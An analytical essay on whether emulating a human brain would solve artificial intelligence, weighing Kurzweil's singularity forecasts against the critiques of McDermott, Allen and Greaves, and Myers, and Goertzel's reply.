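# Would simulating a human brain solve artificial intelligence? The dispute over Kurzweil's route to the singularity

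## Kurzweil's argument from copying the brain to the singularity

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, so that the model thinks and acts as the brain did. Nobody has done this for a person or any other mammal. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made studying and copying the brain central to his forecast for machine intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that faster computers and better brain scans would bring machines to human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and that machine intelligence would then far surpass unaided human intelligence.

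Even if engineers one day run a human mind on a machine, they may not have solved artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in 2006 that running a copy of a brain is different from knowing how intelligence works. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2007 that Kurzweil had never confused the two.

Much of the dispute comes from conflating four achievements. Running a mind means having a machine that thinks as some person thinks. Understanding a mind means having a theory of intelligence that explains which features make a system intelligent, and why, well enough for someone to design a different intelligent system. Designing a new mind means building one that isn't a copy of anyone's, and making a better mind means building one more capable than any human being. Some of these can be achieved without others. A gardener can grow an apple tree from a cutting without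 learning anything about photosynthesis, and breeders produced faster horses long before anyone knew about genes. Kurzweil and his critics disagree in large part about whether the same is true of minds.

### Terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another; Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has about a hundred trillion connections. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It resembles a wiring diagram, so a simulation also needs a description of how the parts behave. Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopes, which detect very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly each synapse acts.

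Many older texts use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished them in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) restate the distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the internal processes behind them. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

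Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. It is still a simulation, because a diary contains far less information than would be needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory from the trace the event left in the brain or report having no such memory.

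The "chosen level" can be coarse or fine. A modeler can treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, divide it into compartments, or track the channels in its membrane through which charged particles flow. Some researchers suspect that a faithful model will have to represent individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the right level a strictly empirical question that is still open. In their view, a model can qualify as an emulation because of how it works, even if it predicts the original inaccurately. They require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the target's neurons.

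This definition does not require the builder to know which of the reproduced causes make the system intelligent. An emulation has to contain them, along with everything else at the chosen level.

Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as chess, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would solve problems across many fields and carry knowledge from one to another. Kurzweil calls AGI "strong AI" and uses the Turing test as his marker for reaching it. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, on any subject, and try to tell which is which. Because the judges see only text, an emulation of an articulate person ought to pass, but so might a machine that works nothing like a brain.

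Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He borrowed the word from mathematics, where the function 1/x grows past any limit as x approaches zero, but he adds that real growth rates stay finite. The statistician I. J. Good had described a narrower idea in 1965, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would build a still better one. Kurzweil includes this loop in his account as one of several processes, along with molecular engineering and a merger between people and their machines.

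### The argument of 2005

Kurzweil's whole argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. He argued that people misjudge projects that are on schedule because they tend to assume linear progress. His favorite example was the sequencing of the human genome. Halfway through the project, researchers had finished only 1 percent of it, but they were on schedule because seven more doublings would take them past 100 percent.

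Kurzweil set out the steps as a long list of principles. The table gives those that lead from the brain to the singularity, and separates the trends he extrapolated from the conclusions he drew.

| Step | Date Kurzweil gave | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| The power of information technology doubles about every year | Under way in 2005 | Extrapolation |
| Hardware reaches the capacity of a human brain | Supercomputers by about 2010, personal computers by about 2020 | Extrapolation, joined to an estimate of the brain's capacity |
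| Brain scanning doubles in resolution every year | Under way in 2005 | Extrapolation |
| Researchers understand in detail how every brain region works | Within two decades | Inference from more data to more understanding |
| Programmers have effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Inference from understood parts to a working whole |
| A computer passes the Turing test | End of the 2020s | Inference from hardware plus software |
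| Machines improve their own design in ever faster cycles | After that | Inference |
| The singularity | 2045 | Extrapolation, joined to a threshold that Kurzweil chose |

The hardware steps are the best documented. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his calculations page by page. It gives a total of about 10^26 calculations a second for all living human brains, or a little over 10^16 for each of the roughly six and a half billion people alive in 2005. Any such number depends on the level of detail. A copy of a particular person's brain would need more computation than a model that only has to do what a human brain does, because the copy has to keep details that the model can leave out.

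Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is rough, but an error in it changes the predicted date relatively little because the argument assumes exponential growth. If computing power doubles every year, underestimating the brain a thousandfold makes the date only about ten years too early. An error in the growth rate matters much more, and so does the assumption that progress in understanding keeps pace with progress in machines.

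In 2005 Kurzweil counted "a couple dozen" brain regions that researchers had modeled, out of several hundred. One model he liked to cite, of the cerebellum at the back of the brain, had more than 10,000 simulated neurons and 300,000 synapses. He observed that the capability of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and that researchers were turning new data into working models without much delay. He concluded that they would have models of all the regions within about twenty years.

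Kurzweil inferred the growth in understanding from the growth in data, which is measured, or at least measurable. AI Impacts notes that he shows understanding to be growing fast "in some sense" but never measures it in years or compares it with the growth of hardware, so his argument doesn't guarantee that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed the same inference. Kurzweil's predicted date has now arrived, and Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that emulation of mouse and human brains was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

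Kurzweil had another reason, besides the pace of data collection, for thinking the brain could be understood. He argued that its design is in the genome, which is about 800 million bytes long. Most of that is repetitive, and by his estimate it compresses to between 30 and 50 million bytes. That is "a level of complexity we can manage," he told an audience at MIT in 2006. On this view, a fairly small set of instructions produces the brain's hundred trillion connections.

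I think this argument proves less than it appears to. A short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome is a recipe for growing a brain inside a body, which itself supplies a great deal of machinery. The genome also contains nothing that a person has learned. It may well put a limit on how much evolved design there is to discover, which would help somebody who wants to build a new mind on the brain's principles, but not somebody who wants to copy a particular adult.

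Kurzweil expected a human-level machine to become superhuman quickly, because a machine that matched people in pattern recognition would already beat them in other ways. Electronic signals travel at close to 300 million meters a second, about three million times as fast as the signals in a mammal's brain, which travel at about 100. Machines recall facts exactly and can pass a skill to one another by copying it. Kurzweil suggested that an intelligence built like a human brain would think at least a million times faster than a person, even on the circuits of 2004.

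The next step in the argument is usually called recursive self-improvement. Once machines can do engineering as people do, they will have access to their own designs and can change them. Each improved machine is a better engineer than the last, so the cycle speeds up. Kurzweil imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and 1,000 times faster, for whom a calendar year would be like a millennium. Faster hardware would provide the extra speed, even for a copied brain that nobody understood. But the extra intelligence has to come from a change in design, and Kurzweil does not derive it from the hardware trend. Access to its own design may also be less useful to a scanned brain than to a program that engineers wrote on known principles, because the brain's design is only a list of neurons and connections, which may or may not show what to change.

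The date of 2045 rests on a separate calculation. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, a thousand dollars buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, and the world spends 10^12 dollars a year on computing. That spending buys a billion times as much, so it adds 10^26 calculations a second of new capacity each year, about equal to all living human brains. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars buys 10^26 calculations a second, so one year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judged that the change in the early 2030s would be too small to count as a singularity but that the change in the mid-2040s would be large enough.

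AI Impacts could not find a reason for drawing the line at a billion. If building machines equal to all of humanity every year would not transform the world in the early 2030s, it is unclear why the mid-2040s should be the turning point. They also point out that the calculation uses the hardware produced in a year when it should use all the hardware in existence, though they think the two would be close in practice.

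The growth rate is a larger difficulty. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and the calculation allows roughly a dozen years, or about five months per doubling. Doubling once a year would not be enough. Kurzweil answered in 2005 that the growth rate itself increases because cheaper computers attract more money for research. The 2045 date therefore depends on the trend accelerating as well as continuing.

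### Hardware and the software of intelligence

Kurzweil thought computers would need more than speed to become intelligent. In his 2005 book he called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and described the organization and content of the brain, its software, as even more critical. He wrote in the prologue that the whole story depends on the idea that people can understand their own intelligence and then "revise and expand it." The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain plainly is. Kurzweil replied that scientists had already modeled neurons and sizable brain regions, and that the models were quickly getting more complex.

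He repeated the point in a debate at MIT with the computer scientist David Gelernter, who doubted that software could ever be conscious. According to the transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), Kurzweil expected exponential growth to improve both hardware and the understanding of the brain, "at least one source of getting the software of intelligence." The words "at least one" leave room for AI that draws little on neuroscience. Chao and Aggarwal (2006) took notes on a talk that Kurzweil gave to senior AI researchers that July. Their notes, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, list several converging sources for what he called the templates of intelligence: ordinary AI research, reverse engineering of the brain, and the study of human performance, especially language.

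In the 2005 book, reverse engineering means decoding the brain's principles of operation, which is a way of understanding it. On this evidence, Goertzel had good grounds for denying that Kurzweil mistook a copy for an explanation. But other remarks by Kurzweil count against that denial. At MIT he recalled arguing with the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio over whether models of the brain would be useful to engineers. Engineers working on speech recognition had taken transformations of sound from models of the auditory cortex and put them at the front end of their systems. Nobody found the result intuitive, but performance jumped. Chao and Aggarwal report that he made a similar remark in July, that one can use what brain science has supplied without understanding how it works and get good results.

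The speech example is evidence that engineers can borrow usefully from the brain before a theory explains why this works, but it is a small case. They borrowed one stage of processing for a system whose purpose and other parts they knew well, and they could immediately measure whether recognition improved. Engineers copying a whole brain would have neither a well-understood system to put it in nor such a quick test of whether it worked.

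In a later book, Kurzweil moved closer to copying the brain. According to a review on Fourmilab, he argued that computers will become powerful enough to emulate an entire human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain responsible for most higher thought, and that engineers could then create human-level intelligence without translating the brain's mechanisms into anything like conventional programming. He expected this to happen first in 2029 and to become routine in the 2030s. McDermott's question about what anyone has learned applies fully here, because the machine would run without anyone having made that translation.

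Kurzweil's writings describe two routes. In the first, researchers scan the brain to find its principles and then build machines based on them, so understanding comes before the machine. In the second, they reproduce the brain's mechanisms closely enough to work, and understand them later or not at all. He moved between the two without much concern, probably because he expected both to succeed at about the same time.

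### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the dates he had given nineteen years earlier, 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He has a bet on the first date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than those of other versions of the test. He also noted that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later to even earlier dates.

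Kurzweil wrote that events had "kept on schedule," but his own figures for computing power support a weaker claim. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation when he was writing as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one about every sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have given a factor of more than 260,000. In the *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* transcript, he counts on thirty further doublings by around 2030. Growth has still been exponential, but slower than the rate he started from, while the 2045 calculation depends on growth speeding up. At sixteen months per doubling, the thirty doublings between the early 2030s and the singularity would take forty years.

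The 2024 book does not rely on that calculation in the same way, and it describes the singularity as a merger of people and machines. Kurzweil predicts that during the 2030s, brain–computer interfaces, which carry signals directly between a brain and a machine, will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to virtual neurons in remote data centers. By 2045, he expects people to have extended their minds many millions of times over. The merger was already in the 2005 book, where he wrote that future machines would still be human, even if they were not biological, but it is more prominent in the later one. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, the New Republic's review of the 2024 book, identifies the "fusing of carbon- and silicon-based intelligence" as the book's real subject. Under this plan, people would extend their brains while still using them, and nobody would need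 to run a copy of a brain first.

Kurzweil's route to human-level AI has changed more. He now credits connectionism, in which a network of simple units learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. By his account, the brain inspired connectionism only abstractly, because its inventors worked before anyone knew in detail how biological networks are organized. He recalls the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that stacking many layers would overcome the failings of Rosenblatt's one-layer machine, but Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. In Kurzweil's history of the method, which gives no role to brain scans, connectionism lacked computing power and training data for the next several decades and took off when both became cheap in the mid-2010s.

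The book still uses neuroscience, but to explain the success of AI methods after the fact. Kurzweil describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and he uses the evolution of the brain to explain why connectionism won out over programs built from explicit rules. He claims only a resemblance to the brain, since a large language model such as GPT-4, which he cites as a step toward general intelligence, is not a brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Copying a mind still comes up, mainly as a question about personal identity. The publisher's description raises the question of who people will become if their minds can be stored and duplicated.

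This means the forecast no longer depends on the argument that once supported it. A machine could pass Kurzweil's test in 2029, as he predicted, even if nobody had emulated a mouse brain or tried his proposed route of copying the human brain. Slow progress in brain emulation is therefore no longer strong evidence against the date.

It does not resolve McDermott's complaint, however. Kurzweil counts letting engineers "solve problems without understanding them" among the advantages of connectionism, and he concedes that the resulting systems tend to be black boxes that can produce correct answers but not an explanation of how they reached them. In 2005 he had expected the machines to result from an understanding of intelligence, but by 2024 he was describing machines that had been built before that understanding was reached.

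## The objection that copying the brain is not understanding it

McDermott raised his complaint in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), a seven-page review of *The Singularity Is Near* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He taught AI at Yale, and in his book *Mind and Mechanism* he defends the view that the mind is a kind of computation. He therefore accepted the idea of a thinking machine but objected to the reasons Kurzweil gave for expecting one.

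### What better scanning is evidence for

Kurzweil took the steady improvement of brain scanners as a reason to expect working models of intelligence. McDermott answered that better scanning helps AI only if researchers also come to understand more deeply what neurons compute, and that the mere possibility of scanning is weak evidence that they will. Goertzel (2007) reports this answer in his reply to it, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*.

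A scan can show how neurons are connected and when they fire without showing what they compute. Suppose it reveals that neuron A makes forty synapses onto neuron B, and that B usually fires just after A does. B might be adding up evidence from many cells, including A. It might be passing on a timing signal, or it might fire only when A and some cell outside the scan are active together. A sharper image of the forty synapses may fit all of these explanations equally well. To choose between them, a researcher still has to propose a computation and work out what else would be true if B performed it, though good data make those predictions easier to test.

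Better scanners remove an obstacle to understanding the brain, but they are only weak evidence that neuroscientists will succeed. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Scanners would probably keep improving even if nobody ever worked out what neurons compute, because physicists and engineers improve them and hospitals pay for them. In an invented example, scanners have a 95 percent chance of improving if neuroscientists are going to succeed and a 90 percent chance if they are not. Someone who started at even odds of success and then saw scanners improve should move only to 51 percent. If scanning had stalled instead, they should have dropped to 33 percent.

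In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, Kurzweil noted that, besides advances in scanning, knowledge of individual neurons was growing rapidly and researchers were recreating ever larger clusters of them that behaved like the originals. These recreations are better evidence than scanner resolution, since a model that behaves like the real cluster at least shows that its makers have the rules roughly right. But this progress is hard to extrapolate, because modelers naturally start where they already have a good idea of what a region does and can check the result, as in the early stages of hearing. Counting finished regions gives these the same weight as the regions behind planning or language, where researchers would first have to discover what the region does.

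McDermott also complained, among other things, that a duplicated brain would not confirm AI, that Kurzweil's account of improvement was circular, and that it matters which of a brain's details a copy preserves. But later critics kept returning to his point about the gap between data and understanding.

### The objection in steps

As a list of premises and a conclusion, the critics' case runs as follows.

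1. To make a working copy of a brain, engineers need a record of its structure and the rules by which its parts behave.
2. To understand a brain, they need to know which of its features make it intelligent, and why those features have that effect.
3. Having the record and the rules does not by itself give anyone this knowledge.
4. To design a different mind, or to improve an existing one, they need this knowledge.
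5. So a copy alone gives its makers neither an understanding of intelligence nor the means to design or improve a mind.

Kurzweil could accept the first two claims without weakening his position, because they do little more than define copying and understanding. The claim that structure and rules don't add up to understanding is more substantial, and there is some evidence for it. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, since 1986. The neuroscientist Christof Koch nonetheless wrote, in a passage that Vice quotes against Kurzweil, that the worm "is for now beyond the ability of computational neuroscience to comprehend." The worm is an imperfect test, since its diagram shows which cells connect but leaves out much of how they behave. Still, it shows that scientists can have a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system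 for decades without understanding how that system works.

The objection depends mostly on the claim that designing or improving a mind requires understanding it. Without that claim, the objection is only about what counts as understanding. Kurzweil could reply that he would rather have the machine than the theory, run his copied minds, and continue toward the singularity by some other means. The critics therefore need to show that no practical method leads from a copy to a better mind unless somebody first works out why the copy is intelligent. This is a strong claim, and a single workable method would refute it. It also tends to get the least argument of any step in the objection, because it looks the most like common sense.

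The conclusion also applies only to a copy alone. It doesn't cover a copy that researchers have experimented on for ten years, and the list doesn't include what they might learn in that time.

### A chess program without its source code

The objection is easier to judge with a familiar example. Suppose a collector owns an old chess program that plays at master strength, on a machine that is about to fail. Its programmers wrote it in readable code, with a sensible name for each quantity and comments explaining the difficult passages. A compiler then translated this code into numerical instructions for one make of processor and discarded the names and comments. The original code has been lost, so the collector has only the instructions.

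A collector copies an old chess program byte for byte onto a laptop and runs it under an emulator, a program that does with each instruction whatever the old processor would have done. The emulator's author needed the processor's manual, which lists every instruction and its effect, but did not need to know the rules of chess. The old program plays on the laptop as it always did and beats the collector every time.

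A conventional chess program does two main jobs. It searches, trying each legal move, each reply to that move, each answer to the reply and so on, down to some depth. At the end of each line of play it applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a score. A simple one might look like this, where each count is the program's own total minus its opponent's:

score = 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns + a × mobility + b × king safety

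Much of the program's skill comes from the terms the programmers included and the values they chose for weights such as a and b. The collector has all of this on the laptop but can't state any of it. The value of b, for example, is one unlabeled number among hundreds of thousands. If a friend asks why the program gave up a pawn on move twenty, the collector can replay each of the millions of instructions that led to the move but still can't explain it in terms of chess. The collector also can't write a stronger program, because that would require knowing, for instance, that the old one gives too much weight to its king's safety once the queens are off the board.

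In the critics' list, the bytes correspond to the brain's structure, the manual to the rules of its parts, and the evaluation function to the features that produce intelligence. But if the collector buys a laptop ten times as fast, the program will look further ahead in the same time and usually play better, though the collector has learned no chess. Kurzweil claimed the same advantage for a brain running on electronic circuits. So the critics' claim that improvement requires understanding is false if extra speed counts as improvement, and they have to restrict it to improvements in design.

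How much that restriction limits them depends on how much extra time helps a mind. A chess program has a procedure that reliably finds better moves when given more time, but people have such procedures only for some tasks. A student who can't follow a proof in a week may follow it after a month, or may be no closer after a year.

The brain is in one respect a harder case for Kurzweil than the chess program, because neuroscientists have to discover the rules of neurons by experiment, while the processor's makers designed and published its instructions. The brain may also contain nothing as compact as the evaluation function the chess programmers wrote. If intelligence is a very large number of small tricks with no short formula behind them, the critics are right that the makers of a copy would not understand it, but copying might also be one of the few ways to reproduce those tricks.

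### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT's *Technology Review*, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves used the objection to dispute Kurzweil's dates. They allowed that a singularity might one day happen but thought it would be "a very long time coming," because his schedule required a huge acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain and they saw no sign of one.

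In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They argued that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

They answered the first with what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. The brain was their main example. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, they wrote that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. They also thought breakthroughs were too irregular to extrapolate. Their examples included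 the discoveries that heavy use can lastingly strengthen a synapse, which is called long-term potentiation, and that parts of the cortex are organized in columns. Findings like these gave neuroscientists new things to explain as well as new explanations.

The brake and Kurzweil's exponential curves can both be real. Suppose that the data on the brain double every year, and that each step in understanding takes twice as much data as the step before. Understanding then advances at a steady one step a year, even though the data grow exponentially. If each step takes four times as much data as the last, researchers manage one step every two years. If it takes only 10 percent more, they manage about seven steps a year, which is faster but still a steady rate. Whether researchers will finish by 2045 therefore depends on how strong the brake is and how many steps remain, not just on whether the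 brake exists.

AI Impacts criticizes Allen and Greaves for giving no figures for the rate of progress or how far there is to go. It also notes that people with at least as much expertise disagree with them about the pace. Without figures, it is hard to tell whether progress is too slow to meet a particular date. Kurzweil disagreed with them about how fast understanding was growing, but he had not estimated it either.

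Allen and Greaves argued that even excellent scans would not be enough to duplicate a brain, because a modeler also has to know how the scanned parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays their comparison with a bird, where a complete diagram of the anatomy is not enough to simulate flight. The comparison is sound, but it supports less than they wanted. A programmer who also knew how muscle contracts, how feathers bend and how small parcels of air push on one another could simulate flight without a theory of lift. The example therefore shows that someone copying a brain needs to know how its parts behave, which McDermott's side had never denied, but not that they need a theory of the whole.

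Within days, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, and that the singularity therefore does not require understanding. This reply is awkward for the critics because Cannon accepts their distinction between copying and understanding, then uses it against Allen and Greaves, who had made understanding a condition of reaching the singularity. But his argument only supports the possibility of a running copy. To get from the copy to a singularity, he still has to deny that improving a mind requires understanding.

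Of Allen and Greaves's arguments, the one about building AI from scratch has held up least well. They wrote that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" nobody could create the software that would set off a singularity. Without that understanding, engineers have since trained language models that work across a great many fields, as Kurzweil now emphasizes. A defender of Allen and Greaves can point out that the singularity has not happened, so nobody has yet shown that this kind of software could start one. But their general conclusion that capable software has to wait for the science of cognition looks much weaker than it did in 2011.

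Kurzweil (2011) replied a week after the article in *Kurzweil Responds*. He first complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book whose title the article played on. The article cited only a 2001 essay, and Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics of that essay and of his 1999 book. Those critics had argued that the exponential growth of computing power would end, that software was "stuck in the mud," that the brain was too complicated, and that some of its capabilities could never run as software.

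This is a fair point about scholarship, and it shows that Kurzweil already knew of the complaint about complexity. But discussing an objection at book length doesn't necessarily answer it. In the book, Kurzweil infers that understanding of the brain is growing because data about it is growing, and Allen and Greaves were questioning that inference. His more interesting answer to people who find the brain too complicated is that they should measure the complexity of its design, on which he thought he could put an upper limit.

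### The size of the genome

Kurzweil had defended that ceiling a year earlier, in a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers of the University of Minnesota, Morris. In August 2010 a press report gave Kurzweil's short calculation, based on DNA, of how much code it would take to simulate a human brain.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the human genome | 3 billion base pairs |
| Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record | 6 billion bits |
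| Eight bits make a byte | 750 million bytes, or "about 800 million" in Kurzweil's rounding |
| Compression, which removes repetition and loses nothing | About 50 million bytes |
| Share that concerns the brain, which Kurzweil put at half | 25 million bytes |
| Conversion at 25 bytes to a line of program | 1 million lines of code |

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, according to the same report, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

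The early steps are ordinary arithmetic and the later ones are estimates. Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes of useful information in *One Half an Argument* and at 30 to 100 million in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. The difference hardly affects his argument, because he estimated that just describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much information as the genome holds.

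He explains the difference by arguing that the genome specifies processes, which start with a good deal of randomness and then organize themselves. A rule such as "grow toward the nearest cells of this type, and keep the connections that prove active" takes one line to write and can lay out a billion synapses.

A rough check suggests that a million is too low, at least for a plain list. Picking out one neuron among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so a list naming the target of each of a hundred trillion connections would take up about 460 trillion bytes. That is nearly 20 million times the 25 million bytes in the table, without recording the strengths of the synapses. Compression would shrink the list, since neurons connect mostly to their neighbors, but anyone copying a brain would still have to obtain information on roughly this scale.

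In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called the calculation's first assumption, that the design of the brain is in the genome, "utterly false." He argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, along with regulatory switches that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells signal to one another during development, and biologists understand only a small fraction of that signaling. In a comparison meant for programmers, he wrote that the genome is the data and the program is the whole process by which an organism develops.

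One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But RHEB's function depends on several other proteins. It activates one cluster of them, which starts the cell making more protein, and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on the rest, because they could not work it out from the sequence. Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from his code. He also predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. He was right, although that same year a program called AlphaFold largely solved one part of the problem he had listed as unsolved, predicting a protein's folded shape.

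Kurzweil answered that Myers had misread him. According to the press report, he expected the brain to be reverse-engineered within one decade, but he had said two. More importantly, he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He had used the genome in what he called an argument from information theory, to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

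In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, which quotes these answers, Myers (2010) accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays but denied that the elements are interchangeable. Pyramidal neurons, one of the main cell types of the cortex, are easy to recognize as a class, but each has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. Myers argued that a cortex built from identical modules would not work as a generic human brain, and certainly not as an emulation of Ray Kurzweil's.

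On information theory, he said that the amount of information in the seed of a process does not limit what the process produces if later events keep adding information. Treating it as a limit would be like counting the transistors in an Intel processor to work out how much information it takes to make every operating system and computer game. He added that programming a perfect emulator of an Intel chip does not also produce the games. In the chess example, Kurzweil's million lines would at best supply the emulator, and the collector would still have to find the chess program.

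Each man was right about a different case, and writing the limit out makes it clear which. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that can produce a given thing. Then, give or take a small constant,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(machinery) + K(input)

Here "machinery" means whatever turns a genome into a body, including the egg cell and the chemistry of proteins, and "input" means everything that reaches the growing brain from outside, including chance events. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes cover only the genome. His ceiling would hold if the machinery and the input added nothing. The RHEB example shows why the machinery matters, because 12 bytes are enough to specify the protein only for a computer that can already work out what a protein with that sequence does.

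Input matters just as much for an adult. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which sided with Myers on this point, listed what a brain needs from its surroundings to organize itself. The visual cortex needs visual input, binocular vision needs input from both eyes, the motor system has to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to a language. A brain without any of this would not be intelligent in the way Kurzweil's forecast requires.

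Kurzweil was probably right that nobody will have to write trillions of lines of code by hand to build a new mind, because it could learn its own details. Much of the input to a developing brain is arbitrary. A child becomes intelligent whether she learns Finnish or Thai, and identical twins do not have identical wiring. But Myers was right that a copy of a particular person would need that person's details.

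Myers's other main criticism, which did not depend on biology, was that Kurzweil gave no baseline for his exponential growth. Kurzweil had no measure, Myers said, of how much scientists know about the brain now, how much they need to know, or how fast they are closing the gap. Myers compared this to putting a penny in the bank and expecting a million dollars in twenty years. At one doubling a year, the penny would become about $10,500. Reaching a million would take a doubling every nine months. Predicting a date from exponential growth requires a starting point, a rate and a target, and Kurzweil had supplied none of them for the understanding of the brain. His reply, as Myers quotes it, corrected the date but did not address this criticism.

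A small design can still be hard to understand. The collector's chess program might occupy a few hundred thousand bytes, perhaps a hundredth of what Kurzweil allowed for the brain's design, and the collector still couldn't explain any of its moves.

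## The reply that a copied brain can be studied and changed

Goertzel replied to McDermott in the same journal in December 2007. He argued that Kurzweil never mistook a copied brain for an explanation of intelligence, and that a copied brain would lead researchers to an explanation because they could study it in ways they can't study a living brain. Lincoln Cannon and some other defenders of the singularity have gone further and claimed that nobody needs the explanation. These claims are independent, so Kurzweil could be innocent of the confusion even if studying a copy taught nobody anything.

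### Goertzel's concession

In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel accepted McDermott's main premise that emulating a human brain is not logically equivalent to solving the problem of AGI. He denied that Kurzweil had ever thought otherwise, and pointed to the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045. Someone who believed that emulating a brain would solve AGI would have little reason to leave that gap, which would give researchers time to learn from the emulated brain.

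The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kurzweil calculated the 2045 date from how much computing power the world would own and did not set aside any of the sixteen years for studying emulations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already criticized a similar gap. His *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) describes a discussion between Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who had popularized the idea of a singularity. Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029, then said that the singularity "would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040." Yudkowsky found it bizarre that minds better than ours could exist for a decade without changing the pace of technology. He concluded that Kurzweil was extrapolating ordinary industrial progress and had no real account of what such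 minds would do. This explanation fits the gap before 2045 better than Goertzel's does, since Kurzweil based that date on projected growth in computing power.

Goertzel also read the brain route as an existence proof, an argument that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. On this reading, Kurzweil was describing one way to reach human-level AI that would work even if every technique AI researchers were using in 2005 failed. Brains would still be intelligent, and if the mind is a kind of computation, a faithful enough emulation of a brain would be intelligent too. An engineer could therefore expect human-level AI to be possible without relying on any theory of intelligence.

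This is a good answer to someone who thinks that machines cannot be intelligent, or that AI research is too lost for anyone to say whether it will ever succeed. But McDermott did not deny that machines could think. His complaint was about what follows once a copied brain is running. The copy would prove that human-level AI is possible, but not that anything beyond it is. Goertzel needed a further argument for that, about chains of minds that improve one another.

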